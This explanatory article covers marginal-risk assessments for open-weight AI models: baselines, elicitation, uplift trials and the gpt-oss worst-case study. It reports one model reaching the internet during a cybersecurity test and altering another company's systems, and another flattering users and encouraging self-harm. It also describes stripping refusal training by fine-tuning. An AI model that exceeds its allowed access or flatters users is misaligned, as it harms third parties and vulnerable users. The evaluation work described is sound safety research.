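# Quality of Marginal-Risk Assessments Published with Open-Weight AI Models

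## What a marginal-risk assessment is

A marginal-risk assessment is a published analysis of how much the release of an AI model adds to the risk that exists without it. The model's developer writes the assessment or hires an outside evaluator to write it. It deals mainly with misuse, such as using the model to help with a cyberattack, a fraud or a biological weapon. The analysis matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, because the developer cannot undo their release.

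### What the developer releases, and what stays behind

A language model is stored as a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets these numbers, and a program combines them with a user's text to produce a reply. Developers of closed models keep the file on their own servers or a partner's and let people send requests to the model, while developers of open-weight models post the file for download.

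Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, count a model as open if its weights are widely available, even if the developer withholds the training data and code or attaches a licence that forbids some uses. They have little confidence in licence restrictions. Meta's attempt to limit who could use its LLaMA 1 model in March 2023 showed how hard such limits are to enforce. The need for expertise and the cost of computing power restrain people more than these restrictions do.

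Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can ask hosting sites to stop offering them, but it has no control over the copies that people already have and can pass on. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month from the hosting site Hugging Face. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a 2026 letter in favour of open weights, also concedes that released weights are beyond the original developer's control.

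Much of what makes a closed model safe to offer is outside the model. Filters block dangerous requests and replies, staff watch for misuse, and the company can close accounts. These safeguards run on the developer's servers and don't come with the model's weights. A developer can publish its filters alongside the weights, but Casper and colleagues call them trivial to disable for anyone who has the model. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, does come with the weights because it changes them. But fine-tuning, a further round of training on chosen examples, can undo it. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, says this takes only minutes in some cases. Thousands of open-weight text models with their safeguards deliberately trained away are already in circulation. An assessment that tests only the model as released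 therefore doesn't test the version a determined attacker would use.

### Risk with the release minus risk without it

Marginal risk is a subtraction:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without the release

Take an invented case. Criminals in some country carry out 10,000 successful phone frauds a year with the tools they have. A developer releases an open-weight model that imitates voices, nothing else changes, and the number rises to 10,100. The marginal risk of the release is 100 frauds a year, an increase of one per cent. The developer can truthfully report that its model adds little. The country still has 10,100 frauds a year, and a reader who concluded from the developer's report that phone fraud was under control would be badly mistaken. (Nor does a small addition stay small if twenty other developers each make one, which is the problem of cumulative risk.)

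The answer also depends on what "without the release" means. Suppose that the developer could have offered the same voice model only through its own service, with monitoring, and that this would have led to 60 extra frauds rather than 100. Opening the weights then adds 100 frauds compared with no release at all, but 40 compared with a closed release. Both figures are correct, but neither is very informative unless the document names the comparison. Kapoor and colleagues allow either comparison but warn against assuming that the closed version would have been safe, because safeguards on closed services also fail. In the example, the estimate of 60 frauds would therefore need supporting evidence.

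Kapoor and colleagues, who popularised the term "marginal risk" in this debate, use it to mean risk relative to a baseline, such as a closed model or a web search. They have had to tell readers that "marginal" does not mean "low", and in one of the two cases they work through, the marginal risk is large.

In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, organised its report *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* around marginal risk. The agency called quantifying marginal risks and benefits "extremely difficult" and recommended that the federal government monitor the evidence as it developed.

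### The US review of new models leaves open weights out

Two years later the government set up a review of advanced models before release, but by all accounts it does not cover open-weight ones. The review is based on the White House's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order directs agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Agencies must also design a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order does not mention open weights, and it provides that none of these measures may be read as a mandatory licence.

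The exclusion appeared in the framework itself, which officials went through with companies on August 4. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relied on people briefed at the White House, the framework covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition, but it provides that nothing in it should restrict open models once they are released. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, also reported the exemption. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, drew on US press reports and added that open-weight models that escape review at first might still face it later if their capabilities jump.

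Outsiders cannot check these accounts against the text, because the administration has not published it. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the range of models covered among the questions outsiders could not settle. In early November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration had declined to give key documents to a nonprofit, the Protect Democracy Project, despite an agreement in September that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit. Several outlets have reported the exclusion, but no public document confirms it.

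MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, reads the exclusion as covering both Chinese and American open models, and thinks it is a mistake. His best example is Meta's Muse Spark. Version 1.1, a closed model, reached the internet during a cybersecurity test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to release the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason why a business decision about weights should exempt that version from the same testing. The usual objection is that testing an open model is pointless because anyone can strip out its guardrails. MacCarthy answers that people can strip them from closed models too. The objection also applies only to tests of the guardrails, and a decision about open weights most needs tests of what the model can do without them.

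For an open-weight model, the developer's own analysis is often the main evidence the public has on the day of release. Government testers sometimes supply more. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published three weeks after the model's release, found its cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, a closed model from February 2026. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute then jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model helped with offensive cyber tasks without resistance but was well behind the leading American models.

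Results like these are a useful check on a developer's claims about capability. To estimate marginal risk from a test score, an assessor also has to specify who would use the capability, what those people could already do, and what stands in their way.

### The six steps

Kapoor and colleagues propose a six-step framework for assessing marginal risk, which borrows from threat modelling in computer security. An analyst repeats the steps for each kind of misuse.

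The first step is *threat identification*. The analyst names the misuse and describes how it would be carried out, by whom, and with what resources, since a lone hacker and a state agency work differently. The second step, *existing risk*, covers how much of this harm occurs, or could occur, without open-weight models. The third, *existing defences*, covers what society already does about it, from spam filters to criminal law.

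In the fourth step, the analyst looks for *evidence of marginal risk*. An open-weight model may only repeat information already on Wikipedia. It may produce something that existing defences already handle, such as a phishing message that an email filter catches whether a person or a model wrote it. Or it may do something new, or do something old in such volume that the defences fail. The fifth step, *ease of defending*, covers how defenders could respond, perhaps with the help of the same models. In the last step, *uncertainty and assumptions*, the analyst writes down what the conclusion depends on, such as a forecast of how fast models will improve or how quickly attackers will adapt.

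The authors applied the framework to two threats and reached sharply different results. One was the automated search for software flaws, where they judged the marginal risk low. Attackers had long had tools for this, including fuzzers, which feed a program odd inputs until it breaks. Defenders had layered security and paid outsiders to report bugs. In February 2024 the authors knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the search with open-weight models, and language models were already helping defenders extend a popular fuzzer.

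The other threat is sexualised imagery of real people made without their consent. This risk was also substantial before open-weight image models. People had used Photoshop for years, and one bot on the messaging service Telegram had used older techniques to produce more than 100,000 such images of women. Open-weight models added to the risk because users could fine-tune them to depict a particular person, then share the tuned model with people who had no skill. Many of these models run on a phone or a laptop, so stopping their spread is not feasible, although the authors think a crackdown on specially tuned models and on the images themselves could work. They judged the marginal risk considerable.

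The first of these cases shows why the sixth step is useful. Because the assumptions were written down, a later reader can see which parts of the argument to recheck. The low estimate for software flaws assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that better models would not much change the balance between attack and defence. Both assumptions were reasonable in early 2024 but need checking again now. CAISI gave Kimi K3 a score of 32% on ExploitBench, which tests the related skill of turning flaws into working attacks. This put it ahead of GLM-5.2, which had been the most cyber-capable open-weight model in June 2026. A developer therefore cannot reuse the 2024 estimate for a 2026 model, although the score does not prove that the marginal risk is now high.

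### From six steps to five criteria

The six steps set out what a researcher should investigate, and Kapoor and colleagues used them to grade seven earlier studies of misuse. A developer's release document must also justify a decision, and they state that the framework is not complete for release decisions. It provides no way to weigh the benefits of openness against the added risk, leaves out the downsides of keeping a model closed, and cannot address dangers nobody has thought of. A developer could complete all six steps, find a large marginal risk, and still release the weights without contradicting its own analysis.

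Later work on release decisions fills that gap. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered approach in which risk assessment and demonstrated safety, rather than ideology or commercial pressure, determine how open a release is. An assessment can determine this only if the developer states beforehand which finding would stop or delay the release, a statement called the withholding condition.

The other four criteria regroup the six steps. Existing risk and the evidence of marginal risk each feed two of them, because people who want to do harm can already turn both to other AI models and to help that involves no AI. The two steps on defences have no criterion to themselves. Existing defences bear on the comparison with closed models, whose safeguards are among those defences, and on the threat model, since they decide which step of an attack is the hard one. Ease of defending belongs partly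 with the threat model and partly with uncertainty, being a forecast. That gives five criteria for judging a published assessment:

| Criterion | What it concerns | Steps that feed it |
|---|---|---|
| AI baseline | Comparison with open-weight and closed models people can already use | Existing risk; existing defences; evidence of marginal risk |
| Non-AI baseline | Comparison with web search, books and other help without AI | Existing risk; evidence of marginal risk |
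| Threat model | Who would cause the harm, with what resources, by what steps | Threat identification; existing defences; ease of defending |
| Uncertainty | How far the estimate could be wrong, and what it assumes | Uncertainty and assumptions; ease of defending |
| Withholding condition | The finding that would stop or delay release | None of the six; later work on release decisions |

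## Comparing the model with AI models people can already use

If people can already download a model that writes working attack code, a new one that does it equally well gives attackers little they didn't already have. To support this claim, a developer has to choose which models to compare with and which tests to run. It also has to put equal effort into getting the best performance from each model, treat their safeguards the same way, and report the difference for each kind of risk. Any one of these choices can change the result by more than the difference the developer is trying to measure.

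### Open and closed baselines

Comparing a new open-weight model with the strongest existing ones gives the most direct estimate of what its release adds, because people can already run those models on their own machines without monitoring. A comparison with the strongest closed models measures it against what people can get through a company's monitored service. Closed models are usually more capable, so this comparison tends to make the new model's capabilities look modest.

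Suppose that the best open-weight model scores 40 on a test of planning cyberattacks, the best closed model scores 70, and a new open-weight model scores 65. Its developer can truthfully report that the new model trails the best closed model by 5 points, but it also scores 25 points higher than any model people could previously run unmonitored. Even if it only tied the closed model, its release could still add risk. Someone planning an attack through a closed service has to get past its filters, leaves a record and may lose the account. With the open-weight model, they could do the same planning without these obstacles.

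The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats this difference as important. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the months between a capability's arrival in closed models and its arrival in open-weight ones as time for defenders to prepare. Defenders would gain nothing from those months if attackers could already get everything they needed from the closed models. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), the social enterprise Concordia AI and Z.ai apply the same reasoning to release decisions. They argue that the same capability is more likely to lead to unchecked misuse when the weights are open, so developers of open-weight models should set more cautious triggers in their pre-release tests.

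Comparing an open-weight model with a closed one can still be useful. Attackers sometimes get past a closed service's safeguards, and if a developer can show how often this happens and how much effort it takes, some of the closed model's capability counts as already available. Also, if experts tested a closed model well and judged it too weak to help a novice make a weapon, an even weaker open-weight model probably is too. But that argument is about total risk rather than marginal risk, since it would hold equally well if no other open-weight model existed.

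### Tests of the dangerous skill

General benchmarks are a poor guide to dangerous skills. CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with Mythos Preview, a closed model from Anthropic. The two models scored almost the same on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with 91.4% for GLM-5.2 and 92.9% for Mythos Preview. But on ExploitBench, which tests attack-building, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Mythos Preview scored 57.2%, a gap of nearly 36 points that an assessor using only the science questions would have missed.

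Public tests can also overstate a model's ability, because their questions may have ended up in its training data. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts open-weight models four to six months behind closed ones on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Similarly, Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's unpublished software test. In a marginal-risk assessment, an inflated score is a bigger worry for an existing model than for the new one, because it makes the new model appear to add less than it does.

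The comparison also depends on the length of the task. AISI ran 70 short tasks, each needing a specific cyber skill, and found GLM-5.2 about level with Opus 4.6, a model four months older. It also ran longer exercises on simulated networks. In one, a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI gives the network result less weight because it has few such exercises. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks cyber skill or because it fails to keep track of a long plan. Still, a developer who ran only the short tasks would get a noticeably different answer from one who ran only the long exercises.

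### Equal elicitation

Evaluators can get very different scores from one model depending on the tools, prompts and further training they give it. In another invented case, a developer tests its new model as shipped and it scores 50, while a rival that somebody has tuned for the task scores 57. The new model seems to be 7 points behind, so the release looks harmless. The developer then gives its own model the same tuning, and it scores 65, 8 points ahead of the rival, although the weights the developer plans to publish haven't changed.

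| | New model | Rival | Apparent difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the rival tuned | 50 | 57 | −7 |
| Both tuned | 65 | 57 | +8 |

Testing both models as shipped treats them equally, but it measures what casual users can do, and a determined attacker will tune the model. Adding 15 points to every untuned score would not correct for this, because tuning helps some models and some skills much more than others.

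Small differences in set-up also affect scores. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics questions, which mostly just specifies the answer format. Without it, GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower. AISI gave the models it compared the same token budget but did not tune its set-up for particular models, and it thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight ones as a result.

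Further training can do far more. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 two months after releasing GLM-5.2. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* quotes the company as saying that both use the same base model and that every gain came from later training. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the new version was capable enough at finding and exploiting security flaws that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls. Few attackers have Z.ai's resources, but later training can clearly raise an open-weight model's score above its release-day level. This applies to the existing models in a comparison as much as to the new one.

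### Safeguards on or off

A model scores zero on any question it refuses, even if it could have answered correctly. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, had this problem when comparing a pre-release model with others. Opus 4 and GPT 5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in some of its tests, but scored higher than the new model on those they answered. SecureBio therefore corrected the scores for refusals, but this correction is imperfect because the questions a model answers may be easier than those it refuses.

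Assessors should test an open-weight model and its open-weight rivals after removing every safeguard that an attacker could remove. They should leave a closed model's filters on if it represents what the public can already get, but turn them off if it serves only as a capability benchmark.

CAISI's report states its settings clearly. For the capability tests, CAISI used versions of the closed models without external filters but left the refusal training in place in every model, including GLM-5.2. Leaving it in place probably made little difference to the exploit scores, since GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten exploit-building tasks on which CAISI checked for refusals. It refused most requests in another CAISI test, where the questions were openly malicious. The nonprofit SaferAI reported no refusals on its own cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier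 on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Refusal rates depend so much on how evaluators word their requests that a developer shouldn't assume a rate from one test applies to another.

### A separate result for each domain

A model that gains 20 points in biology and loses 10 in each of two other fields has an average change of zero. Its developer could report no overall increase in capability while releasing the most dangerous biology model available.

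CAISI avoids this by calculating one ranking for all its tests and another for cyber tests alone. Both use item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model has an even chance of solving a question when its ability equals the question's difficulty. On CAISI's charts, a 400-point rise in ability multiplies the odds of success by ten, raising an even chance to about 91%. By this measure, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched GPT-5.2 from December 2025 overall, which put it about six months behind. It was only four months behind on cyber, where the danger was greater.

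### OpenAI's gpt-oss study

The most thorough published comparison of this kind accompanied OpenAI's release of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Earlier open-weight releases, such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, had come with figures on how often the model, as released, refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) set out to measure how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss. They wanted to know whether it was more capable than existing models, how much its scores could rise with stronger elicitation, and how easily outsiders could achieve the same increase.

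They studied biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, also covers AI that speeds up AI research. They left this out because they thought gpt-oss was too far from the danger level in that area for tuning to matter. In biology, a model reaches the framework's "High" level if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could otherwise get, in creating known biological threats.

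The team simulated a technically skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They trained copies of gpt-oss to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero while preserving the model's general ability. They then trained one copy further on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on cybersecurity challenges. OpenAI did not release these copies.

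For biology, the authors compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The closed baseline was OpenAI's own o3, in a version that didn't refuse. It stood in for what a skilled attacker might extract from a closed service by tricking it or by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. The four in-house tests covered practical know-how that is hard to find in print, long-form questions about the stages of making a biological threat, errors in published laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA), and errors in unpublished ones (TroubleshootingBench). *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* gives these scores, in per cent:

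| Model | Practical know-how | Long-form questions | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss as shipped | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| gpt-oss, refusals removed | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| gpt-oss, fully tuned, with browsing | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 68.7 | 74.4 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 74.6 | 66.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 67.8 | 76.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
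| o3, refusals removed, with browsing | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |

The zero in the first row is entirely due to refusals, so an assessment based only on that row would have reported that gpt-oss had no knowledge of the subject.

Fully tuned gpt-oss scored well below o3 on both protocol tests and about the same on the other two. In the paper's text, gpt-oss leads by one point on practical know-how, but in these scores and OpenAI's model card, o3 is ahead. Some of the tests have error margins of several points, so the discrepancy matters little. No model reached OpenAI's baseline for strong human experts on either protocol test (54% on ProtocolQA and 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench). On four further biology tests that SecureBio ran with OpenAI, tuned gpt-oss scored on average about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

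Among the open-weight models, tuned gpt-oss was generally the strongest, but the comparison was uneven. Wallace and colleagues did not tune the other three models or give them a browser in the in-house tests, and they acknowledge that this underestimates those models' worst-case capabilities. Browsing alone raised gpt-oss's score on practical know-how from 67.0 to 75.4, so its lead of about one point over Kimi K2 might well disappear if Kimi K2 could browse too. Unlike in the invented example, the unevenness here exaggerates what gpt-oss adds, which makes the paper's conclusion that it adds little easier to believe.

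It is fairer to compare the three rival models with the second row of the table, because the rivals had no browser and the evaluators had used workarounds to get past their refusals. On three tests, at least one rival beat gpt-oss. On TroubleshootingBench, gpt-oss led the best rival by about five points, and even the released version had a statistically significant lead. This is the best evidence for the paper's more worrying finding, that the release might add a small amount of biological capability to what open-weight models already offered.

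A general benchmark would not have shown that lead. The day after the release, Willison (2025) quoted the testing firm Artificial Analysis, whose index of general ability ranked gpt-oss-120b behind both DeepSeek R1-0528 and a version of Qwen3.

The cybersecurity results were weaker, and tuning hardly changed them. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the tuned model finished three percentage points behind o3 on professional-level hacking challenges. On five simulated networks, every model scored 0% without help. Removing refusals gained nothing because the model as shipped already attempted all the cyber tasks. Most of its failures came from bad time management and clumsy use of tools. The only comparison was with o3, so there was no open-weight baseline. The cyber result supports the claim that gpt-oss was below a dangerous level in absolute terms, but it doesn't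 measure how much gpt-oss added to what other open-weight models could do.

METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed the tuning method before release. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI limited the review to suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days. METR made 17 recommendations and judged that OpenAI had implemented five of the six most urgent, including more training data that resembled ProtocolQA and a clearer description of the attacker's resources. The sixth was to provide clear criteria for "High" capability, which OpenAI has not published. METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. It also notes that, outside the study's threat model, a biotechnology start-up could retrain gpt-oss heavily for honest purposes and publish the result, and an attacker would then benefit from a much larger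 budget without paying for it.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was small, and OpenAI released the model partly on that basis. The evidence supports that conclusion well for biology as of August 2025, but only partly for cybersecurity. Readers can't use it to judge how much risk a release would add now, because much stronger open-weight models have appeared since.

### Cost and ease of use

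Two models with the same test score can differ in how many people can use them and how often. Wallace and colleagues treated test scores as the only source of marginal risk, and they list this among their study's limitations. Artificial Analysis called gpt-oss-120b the most intelligent model that could run on a single H100, a data-centre chip, and noted that it was much smaller than the DeepSeek and Qwen models that ranked above it. A model that only matches its rivals on a test but needs much less hardware could make the capability available to people who couldn't use it before.

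The price of a run varies just as widely. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro was the weakest of the four here, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Opus. Repeated attempts can partly make up for a model's lack of skill. Wallace and colleagues calculated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level hacking challenges. They thought this feasible for a well-funded attacker searching privately for flaws in published code, but much less so for one who must avoid detection on a live system. An assessment that reports only the score from a fixed number of attempts doesn't show what an attacker could achieve with more attempts or how much they would cost.

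### How quickly the baseline moves

OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, then added Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 when they came out during the study. Against DeepSeek alone, tuned gpt-oss would have led by 7 points on practical know-how, but with Kimi K2 included, the lead was about 1 point. SecureBio finished its analysis before the two newer models came out, so its comparison did not include them.

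As this case shows, comparing a new release with an outdated open-weight rival usually makes the release look riskier than it is. Overstating the risk may be cautious, but it still leaves readers without a usable estimate. Adding newer rivals, however, makes it easy to overlook the cumulative risk that Wallace and colleagues warn about, because each release raises the baseline for the next.

Researchers usually measure how far an open-weight model trails closed models in months, counting from the earliest closed model that had already reached its score. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, uses the Artificial Analysis index and finds a lag of almost ten months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and 3.4 months for GLM-5.2. The smallest lag in the analysis was 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Only 23 of the 324 open-weight models it tracks beat every earlier open-weight model,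 so most releases did not raise the open-weight baseline on this index.

The research group Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models lag in general ability and in cybersecurity separately. Its *Open-weight models* lists a general lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the cybersecurity lag at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open-weight model.

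| Source | Date | Field | Leading open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | not given | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | not given | 4 months on average |
| yaroslavvb | Mid-2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| AISI | Mid-2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

The rows in the table don't form a trend, because the tests differ. AISI had earlier measured a cyber lag of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025, so on its tests the gap had narrowed by mid-2026. Epoch AI's later and slightly larger figure doesn't show that the gap has widened again. The table does support the claim that open-weight models have lagged further behind in cybersecurity than in general ability, so a developer who quotes the general figure in a cyber assessment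 will probably make them look closer to the frontier than they are.

A lag in months also can't replace the comparison with other open-weight models, because it doesn't show how far a new release would raise the best capability that people can already download. That capability is now high. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A developer preparing an open-weight release in December 2026 has to measure its cyber risk against a model that can do this. If the comparison is more than a few months old, the developer probably needs to run the tests again.

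## Comparing the model with web search, books and other non-AI help

If existing open-weight models already give novices a lot of dangerous help, a new model that gives about the same amount will look harmless beside them. This comparison correctly shows a small difference between the models, but it leaves out the much larger difference between having AI and not having it. To measure that, an assessor has to compare the model with search engines, textbooks, videos and other non-AI help.

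### How an uplift study works

The most direct way to make this comparison is an uplift study. Researchers recruit people of a stated skill level and randomly assign them to groups, called arms, that get the same task and the same amount of time. The control arm uses ordinary resources such as web search, and another arm also has the model. Graders score the work without knowing which arm produced it, and the difference in success rates is the uplift. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may already be better at the task than people who don't.

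The difference can also be negative, since a novice who trusts a model's wrong answer may do worse than one who had to look the answer up. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support.

"Novice" needs a definition too. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) accepted people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory techniques. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) required biology participants to have taken at least one college course in the field but excluded anyone who had finished a degree in it. A result for one of these groups may not hold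 for the other, and neither study covers trained biologists.

### What the control arm may use

Ordinary web search now includes AI, because Google puts AI-written overviews above its results. Hong and colleagues blocked these overviews for the control arm, along with every chatbot they knew of. Researchers who block AI measure what it adds to the rest of the web, while those who leave the overviews on measure what a chatbot adds to the AI already in search, which will usually be less. Either control can be useful, but readers need to know which one a study used.

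Researchers can also give the control arm less help than people have in real life. Participants in the Hong trial could read discussion forums but not post on them, and they couldn't email or message anyone. Someone working at home could ask a stranger for advice. If a chatbot partly replaces such help, the restriction makes AI appear to add more than it would outside the trial.

A generous control arm can make the benefit of AI look smaller. In one virology test in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave participants the published paper on which the test was based. The control arm scored 58% and the arm with AI scored 53%, a difference too small to be meaningful. The arm with AI did better on the other seven tests. The researchers suspect that having the paper spared participants the literature search, where AI would have helped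 most, although a missing section of the instructions and some refusals by the models also affected this test.

### Three arms instead of two

An assessor can compare a new model with both web search and an existing open-weight model by running a trial with three arms. For example, novices could attempt a laboratory task with web search alone, with web search and the existing model, or with web search and the new model.

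| Arm | Success rate | Gain over no AI | Gain over the existing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 5% | – | – |
| Web search and existing open model | 11% | 6 points | – |
| Web search and new model | 12% | 7 points | 1 point |

The new model adds 7 points to what people could do without AI, but existing AI already provided 6 of those points. A developer who publishes only the 1-point gain over existing AI can call the release nearly harmless, while a critic who quotes only the 7-point gain can blame the new model for all of it.

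A good document reports both. The 1 point is the better estimate of what this release changes, as long as the existing model remains available. The 7 points show how much AI as a whole has raised the risk, which a government would want to know when deciding whether to screen DNA orders more strictly. The larger number also includes risk that has built up over several releases. Six earlier releases could each have added 1 point, raising the risk from 5% to 11%, while each developer truthfully reported that its own model made little difference.

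The larger number matters even more if the existing model is closed, because its owner could improve the filters or shut the service down. The new model's contribution would then rise from 1 point towards 7, and its developer could not withdraw the released weights.

Researchers sometimes compare AI models only with each other. In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model, using one of two closed models from Anthropic. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. A difference like this helps estimate marginal risk, but it doesn't show how either group would have done with a search engine.

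### The first studies, with 2023 and 2024 models

Early studies found little or no uplift. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an exercise at the research institute RAND in which fifteen teams planned a biological attack, some with the internet alone and others with a language model as well. The two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability. Gupta and colleagues give the p-value as 0.64, meaning chance alone would produce a gap at least that large almost two times in three. With so few teams, only a very large effect would have been statistically significant, and the models dated from the summer of 2023.

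OpenAI ran a larger study of GPT-4 with 100 participants. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes the result as at most a mild, non-significant gain in accuracy compared with using the internet.

Meta's tests are the closest precedent for an open-weight release. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), 31 novices and 31 experts in offensive security attempted a hacking challenge with only the internet, then a different challenge of similar difficulty with both the internet and Llama 3 405B (released as part of Llama 3.1). Neither group improved significantly. Because everyone worked without the model first, practice could have raised the second score, which makes the lack of improvement somewhat more convincing. But if the second challenge was a little harder, it could have hidden a real gain. Randomizing the order of the two conditions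 would have dealt with both problems.

Meta also tested whether Llama 3 helped people plan chemical and biological attacks. For cyberattacks, its *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) concluded that the model did not appear to help significantly more than the open web does, but still advised companies hosting it to run a filter.

All of these results concern models that are now more than two years old, and the biological studies evaluated written plans. Researchers have since tested stronger models, including in one laboratory study.

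### Large gains at a computer

Zhang and colleagues gave novices eight sets of difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest set. Novices in one condition could use web search with the AI overviews turned off. Those in the other could also use several models from early and mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17% when they had AI. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Accuracy itself was about three and a half times as high. Novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that had expert scores. However, only ten people did most of the written tests, and they alternated between the two conditions, so the result is stronger evidence about these questions than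 about novices in general.

On most of the tests, the best model scored higher alone than the novices did with its help. The result of an uplift study therefore depends on both what the model can do and how well people use it. People may get better at using a model after its release, even if the weights never change.

### Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial

Hong and colleagues tested similar models in a real laboratory. The research nonprofit Active Site ran the trial in the summer of 2025, with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Participants worked alone over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. Participants got safety training, a stocked laboratory and a statement of each goal, but no protocols, and they had to work out which materials they needed.

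The 76 people in the control arm had the web without AI. The other 77 also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters for dangerous requests) turned off. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before random assignment. The main measure, which the researchers registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing the virus.

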